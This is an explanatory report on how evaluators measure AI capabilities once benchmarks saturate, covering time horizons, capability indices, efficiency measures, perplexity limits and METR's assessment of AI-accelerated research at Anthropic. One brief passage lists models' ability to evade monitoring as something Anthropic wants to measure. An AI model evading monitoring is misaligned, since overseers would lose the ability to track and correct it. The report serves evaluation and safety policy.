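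In March 2026, Cotra thought her METR colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks, similar to the existing ones, that could measure agents' true abilities. She pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, projects that would each have taken a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested.

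Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests that this kind of success is possible because the projects are very precisely specified, which lets an agent improve its work step by step while it runs. With MirrorCode, for example, the original program defines what the copy should do. This makes the copy easy to score, but it also gives the agent a clear target at every stage of the work.

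The projects that take the least work to turn into long tasks may therefore be unusually easy for their length. If evaluators use them for most of a suite's longest tasks, they will overestimate how well agents handle long projects without such a clear target.

Epoch AI thinks long software tasks can still be made harder. It suggests asking an AI system to write a C compiler that works as well and runs as efficiently as commonly used ones. This is much harder than writing one that merely works, and evaluators can compare the result with existing compilers.

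### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026. The update covers public models and focuses on abilities relevant to AI research and development. TH2, the task suite it reports on, includes much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that depend on the model's judgement.

By then METR's published suite had been inadequate for months. The update came 196 days after METR warned about measurements above 16 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the best models' time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2.8 over that period.

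*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A time horizon of a working week is close to what the trend on the old suite would imply. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons had doubled every 131 days from then, the best models would have reached about 36 hours by 1 September, when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought them to about 45 hours. The results on the new tasks therefore support the view that rapid growth continued above TH1.1's ceiling, but "a working week" is too round a figure to show which rate is right.

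The faster rate also depends on how METR set the difficulty of the new tasks. Faisal reports that most of the human times for these tasks are estimates. Using estimates let METR avoid much of the cost in Chan's calculation, but it gives less protection against an error shared across the tasks. Suppose the recorded lengths are correct for short tasks but twice too long for tasks listed as 16 times longer. Models that appear to have doubled their horizon four times over that range would have doubled it only three times. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.8 months, slower than the 131 days (about 4.3 months) measured with TH1.1.

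If the doubling time of 3.6 months is right, models' time horizons will grow from a working week to a working month in about seven months. METR would need a good number of tasks longer than a month to measure them, but it took almost ten months to get from TH1.1 to the November update.

### Tasks that require judgement

Evaluators can make tasks harder without making them longer. METR also added tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

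METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is unclear how a model could be above the bar if none of its evaluations were useful. Perhaps a design only had to be promising to meet the bar, and would still need changes before METR could run it.

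The result still gives evaluators clear evidence of work that the strongest models do badly, which TH1.1 no longer did. The strength of the upper bound it gives depends on the number of attempts. If a model had submitted ten designs and none was useful, its true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Even a rate of one in ten might satisfy a researcher who can quickly recognize a good design.

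METR has few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that judgement-heavy tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. METR can therefore report a doubling time for work that software can check, but not for choosing a research direction or judging an argument.

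Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

### Could models write the tests?

The evaluation-design task is also relevant to Chan's assumption that people will keep building tests at roughly the same speed as models improve. If models could design good evaluations themselves, evaluators could build tests faster as models improved, and the cost of a new task might fall.

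METR's results suggest this had not happened by November 2026, at least for designing a whole evaluation, but the move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year suggests it could happen soon. AI systems already help with narrower jobs. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an agent to look for faults in more than 34,000 benchmark tasks.

Even if models wrote the tasks, someone would still have to check that each task was fair and that its scorer worked. Evaluators would also have to measure how long people take on some of the tasks if they wanted results in hours. A suite written by models might leave out the kinds of work that models understand badly, and an upper bound needs to cover that work. Evaluators could look for these gaps by having people write a small part of the suite and comparing scores on the two parts.

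### Giving up one convenience

Epoch AI proposes that benchmark designers stop making the kind of test that models have mastered. It says the usual reasoning benchmark has four convenient features. The benchmark uses only text, each task takes an expert a few hours at most, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than AI. Epoch AI considers this combination obsolete but argues that tests can still measure plenty if they give up any one of the four, though they will take more time and money.

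The easiest way to build a task that is hard for AI is to use images instead of text. Epoch AI's furniture puzzle needed only a flat-pack kit, some labels and photographs, and informal trials suggest that people can solve it in well under half an hour. Epoch AI says one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week. These tests are easy to build because AI is worse at seeing than at reading, so they can't establish an upper limit on AI's ability in areas that need little vision, such as hacking.

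Evaluators can move beyond short tasks without hiring experts for weeks. Some older benchmarks fill a model's input with data and test whether it can keep track of everything at once. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one such benchmark, GraphWalks, while earlier models scored less than 40%, so Epoch AI thinks this approach may not remain useful for much longer. Epoch AI is more interested in games such as Magic: The Gathering, a card game that requires both planning and tactics. Each game is fairly short, but a model could play many in a row, and evaluators could measure whether it improves with practice as people do.

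In May 2026 Epoch AI thought the existing evidence, though patchy, showed that models did not improve in this way. Evaluators need many series of games to tell two models apart with such a test, because each series produces only one result about learning.

Of the conveniences in task design, easy grading excludes the most real work. Hong, an Epoch AI employee, asked models to do parts of his job, including rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset. Such tests can still find limits in what models can do. In November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

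Human grading has to be repeated for every new model, whereas a human baseline can be reused. If a suite has 50 tasks, each model attempts every task six times, and a grader needs two hours per attempt, grading would take 600 hours per model. After six models, it would have taken 3,600 hours, more than the 3,200 hours of baselines in Chan's example.

Epoch AI suggests using contests and reviews in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human solutions. An AI could also submit an article to a law review, enter a short-story contest or compete for a best-paper award at a machine learning conference. Evaluators could then rely on experienced judges and an established standard. But they would have to wait for the next contest, and a developer deciding whether to release a model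 next month may not have time.

The last convenience is that human experts outperform the models, and evaluators can sometimes do without it and still grade automatically. In optimization problems, for example, a program can time a model's code even when that code runs faster than the best human version. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well they can carry out the later stages of training another model.

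METR now relies on a test of this type. In September 2026, it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check, based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. The original NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A model can always try to beat the last record, so the test has no fixed score at which it saturates.

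However, such scores are hard to interpret. Cutting a training run from ten minutes to nine may take an afternoon, while cutting it from three minutes to two may be impossible. When a model beats the best human result, there is no human time to compare with the model's, so researchers can use the score to rank models but cannot easily convert it into a time horizon. A single task also gives little evidence about other kinds of research.

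### Problems nobody has solved

*FrontierMath: Open Problems* takes the same idea further by using unsolved problems. Epoch AI collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI says such problems are hard to find, but once one is ready, evaluators can give it to any number of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one that would have taken a human expert an estimated one to three months.

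Solving an open mathematics problem is strong evidence of a model's ability, since the model cannot have memorized an answer that nobody had found. Evaluators also don't have to pay for human baselines. But failure provides only a weak upper bound, because a model could fail every problem in the set and still be better than every living mathematician. Nobody knows whether an unsolved problem needs another month of work or another century, and some may have no solution of the kind people are looking for.

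The results also may not apply to other work. Like chess, proving a theorem involves a search guided by intuition, with clear rules about what counts as a valid step. A model could become very good at this while remaining poor at running a laboratory or managing a project. The approach can also be used in cybersecurity, where unknown flaws in widely used software can serve as unsolved problems, as they did in OpenAI's tests of Astra.

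Strictly speaking, each problem can be used only once. After somebody publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training, and their scores will overstate their ability. Evaluators can partly avoid this by testing several models at the same time. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems in mathematics with no published solution. If it released a batch in June, evaluators could give the problems to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 that month and compare them without worrying that any of them had seen the answers.

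Comparing models across batches is harder because the batches may differ in difficulty. Suppose the best model of one year solves 30% of the first batch, and its successor solves 30% of the second. The successor may be no better, or its problems may have been harder. Evaluators can find out by giving the second batch to the older model. If the older model solves only 15% of it, the second batch is harder and the successor is better.

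This works only while the older model is still available, and METR had already lost access to some of its earlier models when it moved to TH1.1. The batches also have to be large. With 20 problems in each, the older model's scores of 30% and 15% would mean it solved six problems in one batch and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

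## Measuring progress without harder tasks

Evaluators can link two batches of problems by giving the second to an older model that has already attempted the first. Linking existing benchmarks in the same way produces a scale that covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark. Other researchers look for information that scores leave out, such as how a model solved a task, how much computing power it needed, or how much faster people worked with its help.

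### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Naam calculated his benchmark horizons, summarizes a model's scores on many benchmarks as one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. It resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

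Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α and the logistic function σ work as they do in METR's curve, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose three models have taken two tests, each with a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 90% | 20% |
| Model C | not tested | 60% |

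Model B's odds of success are 9 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 4 on the hard one, so moving to the hard test divides the odds by 36. Model C's odds on the hard test are 3 to 2, so its odds on the easy test should be 36 times higher, or 54 to 1, which is a score of 98%. Models A and C never took the same test, but we can use Model B's results to estimate that C is about four units (the natural logarithm of 54) of capability above A.

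One shared model is enough here only because the slopes are known. To estimate the hard test's slope as well as its difficulty, researchers need at least two models with scores on both tests. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The index provides a longer record of progress than any single benchmark could. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The index also correlates fairly well with the logarithm of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85). Based on that relationship, a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons doubling about every four months, close to the 131 days METR measured.

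Joining benchmarks does not raise the measurement ceiling, though. If Model D were one unit more capable than Model C, it would score 99.3% on the easy test, compared with C's 98.2%, and 80% on the hard test, compared with C's 60%. Almost all the evidence that D is better comes from the hard test. Once models saturate the hardest benchmark in the index, the index can't separate them.

A single number also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A model with an average overall score could still be exceptional at hacking, so the index cannot set an upper bound on any particular dangerous skill.

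The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that item response theory assumes test items are independent once ability is known, which can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. If a developer trains a model heavily on coding, for example, its scores on several coding benchmarks will rise together.

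### Order without distances

Critics object that capability scales rank models without establishing how far apart they are. The size of each gap depends on the curve that converts capability into scores, and researchers choose that curve.

Suppose three models score 50%, 75% and 90% on a test. Their odds of success triple at each step, from 1 to 3 to 9, so the two gaps in capability are equal on a logistic curve. On a Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives Barry tried on METR's data, the second gap is about twice the first. Both curves fit the three scores exactly and rank the models in the same order.

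With many benchmarks, researchers can check which curve fits better, but only if they assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape. That is a strong assumption when some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams and others are programming projects.

Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. After METR's March correction, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. This increase was larger in hours than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, but in doublings it was about an eleventh of the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6. The test results alone don't show which description is better.

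Claims that progress has accelerated are especially vulnerable to distortions in the scale, because they compare gaps on different parts of it. Ho and colleagues found that the index's growth rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. METR's horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, which seems to confirm the finding, but both trends may have steepened partly because the tests changed. Reasoning models appeared that year, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where such models are strongest.

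Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test their method of detecting acceleration. It typically detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend using it to decide what to investigate further.

These objections leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged. They matter much more for a safety policy whose threshold is "twice as fast", because a doubling on one scale may be a smaller change on another.

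### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

A pass records only that a model solved a task, while the transcript also shows how the model reasoned, which tools it used and whether it had to correct itself. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether this information can distinguish between models that have all solved the same tasks.

The researchers simulated saturation using older results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and counted a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They used only transcripts of successful attempts at these tasks, so success provided no information.

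The most accurate method was to have an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs. The researchers used earlier models of known ability to convert the judge's comparisons into an estimate of each new model's ability. They checked this against the model's actual performance on the harder tasks, which they measured with item response theory. For comparison, they also calculated the error from assuming that every new model was as capable as the average earlier one. The table gives the mean squared errors for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026:

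| Field | Assuming the earlier average | Comparing transcripts in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Overall squared error fell by a factor of 5.3, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. Within individual domains, the improvement was statistically significant only for coding and cybersecurity. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or used simple features such as length, were less reliable.

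The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the baseline assumes that new models are no better than old ones. An evaluator who assumed half a year of normal progress would probably have beaten that baseline too.

The researchers found a more serious problem when they repeated the test on earlier periods. In mathematics, the judges underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.2 for those models, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same half-year. An evaluator who used such estimates as an upper bound would have been most wrong when a new kind of model arrived, and would have thought it weaker than it was.

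The method's accuracy also depends on access to the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models often keep private. Without it, the squared error more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. The method still beat the baseline for all six closed models tested in coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Transcripts could therefore help evaluators rank new models while they wait for a harder suite. But the researchers knew their estimates were accurate only because they had checked them against harder tasks. That check would be impossible if a model had solved every available task.

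### Efficiency as a measure with no top score

A score cannot exceed 100%, but the computing power a model needs to reach a given result can keep falling. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this to measure experimental research taste, which it defines as skill in designing experiments and interpreting the results.

TasteVal has eight research problems, such as selecting training data or training a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate agent based on Opus 4.8 writes all the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. The model then uses the results to plan the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within a limit of 120 hours.

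Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. This means the model gets the same result with half the chip time, whereas a unit of the Epoch index has no such practical meaning.

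Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores from the same runs, they found no acceleration, with performance relative to the experts doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

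Diminishing returns can explain why the same runs produce both trends. Suppose each doubling of chip time raises a model's score by 5% of the expert's final score. A model that finishes 5% above the expert matched the expert's result in half the time, so its multiplier is 2. If it finishes 10% above, the multiplier is 4, and at 15% it is 8. Steady gains in the final score then appear as exponential growth in efficiency.

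The choice between the two measures affects forecasts considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They caution that the new date assumes the trend will continue and that TasteVal is representative of research at the leading developers.

Once a model beats the expert, its efficiency multiplier depends only on how quickly it matched the expert's best score, so the multiplier doesn't reflect any further improvement in the model's final result. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by using GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as additional reference points and multiplying the ratios between them. Evaluators can keep adding newer models as references without writing harder tasks, though each additional ratio adds some error.

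TasteVal's tasks also favour quick feedback and clear scores, and they always supply the problem, so they do not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to judge pairs of AI safety research proposals. It labels 92 pairs based on the preferences of experienced researchers, and estimates that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given the margin of error of about ten points.

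This leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but the standard is human opinion. If a model became a better judge than the researchers, its correct disagreements would count as mistakes.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that doesn't use tasks at all. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to compare their models by how well they predict text. For a text of N words or word fragments, the standard definitions are

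loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower is better. Evaluators need no human baselines or scorers, and a large body of text gives a very precise figure.

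OpenAI proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can sufficiently understand and monitor their models' behaviour. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also accounts for better training methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow stronger models every year.

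Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

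*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's post that show how much this leaves out. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it ranks below o1 and o3 on the index. Ranking finished models by loss can therefore put them in the wrong order, which is a more basic error than misjudging the gaps between them.

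Kaplan's other two objections concern limits based on loss. A developer could change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

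*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov considers this far from certain, partly because a developer that could no longer lower its models' perplexity would have more reason to improve them in other ways.

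According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### How much AI speeds up people's work

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure a speedup. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

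A speedup has no top score, and the developers bring their own tasks, so METR doesn't need to build a harder suite as models improve. But the method depends on developers being willing to work without AI, and that willingness had fallen by the time METR reported newer data in February 2026. Some developers declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

The measured speedup is too small when developers leave many of the tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If every task takes an hour without AI, using AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer leaves out four fifths of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 8%. This problem is likely to get worse as AI becomes more useful.

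Trials are also slow, and they measure what a person and a model achieve together. A model that barely helps an expert maintain familiar code may still be able to complete a dangerous project alone, so a small speedup does not set an upper bound on its abilities.

Surveys are faster and don't require anyone to give up AI, but METR's trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. *wunan's shortform* discusses an Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x. A few large answers can produce such a gap, as when answers of 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 give a median of 2 and a mean of 3.2. wunan did not believe the survey's figures, citing METR's finding.

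Counts of finished work avoid the problem of memory but can overstate progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if coding were eight times faster, a project in which coding had taken half the time would be finished only 1.8 times as fast.

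A partial speedup can still matter for safety. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk assessment, which relied partly on the survey of 16 staff, overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR's later evaluations of Anthropic's models addressed this question directly. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten working days. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

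METR was also carrying out a much deeper investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple close to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

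The main public evidence is the AECI, an index that METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

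The objection about capability scales also applies here, because the 1.9 figure comes from comparing gains at two levels of ability. Its confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the scale is uneven.

Some of the evidence comes from models the public cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the results from public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the results from internal models rule this out. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

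The exact figure matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling in the rate of progress. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public analyses give figures both above and below 2, so they cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed it.

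METR had stronger evidence but could not publish most of it. It could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

Readers of the public documents can miss details about how much AI has sped up research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

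### Speed, openness and trust

A fixed suite is still faster than an investigation of this kind. METR can test a model on its suite in one to two weeks, while its assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for the best models' time horizon to grow by about half on TH1.1's trend. A developer that has to decide on a release within days could use a suite, an efficiency test or a comparison of transcripts, but could not wait for a randomized trial or a full assessment.

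Outsiders can also check results from a task suite more easily than perplexity figures, which for closed models come from the companies themselves. Anyone with access to a model can run it on the public tasks, and Ho and colleagues published the code for their index.

But developers can train on published tasks, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn keep theirs private. Publishing internal data can also help competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can see where OpenAI stands from the perplexity figures it publishes, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions.

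When an assessment relies on private evidence, the public has to trust the assessor. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which is a reason to trust it, but METR depended on the company for access and gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information. A developer that dislikes an assessor's conclusions could refuse access the next time. If outsiders can run a task suite themselves, they can at least check a disputed score.

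The private evidence may still be worth having because it covers unreleased models and real research, which no public suite can cover. One way to let more people examine it is for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full report and the data behind it. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz supports it.
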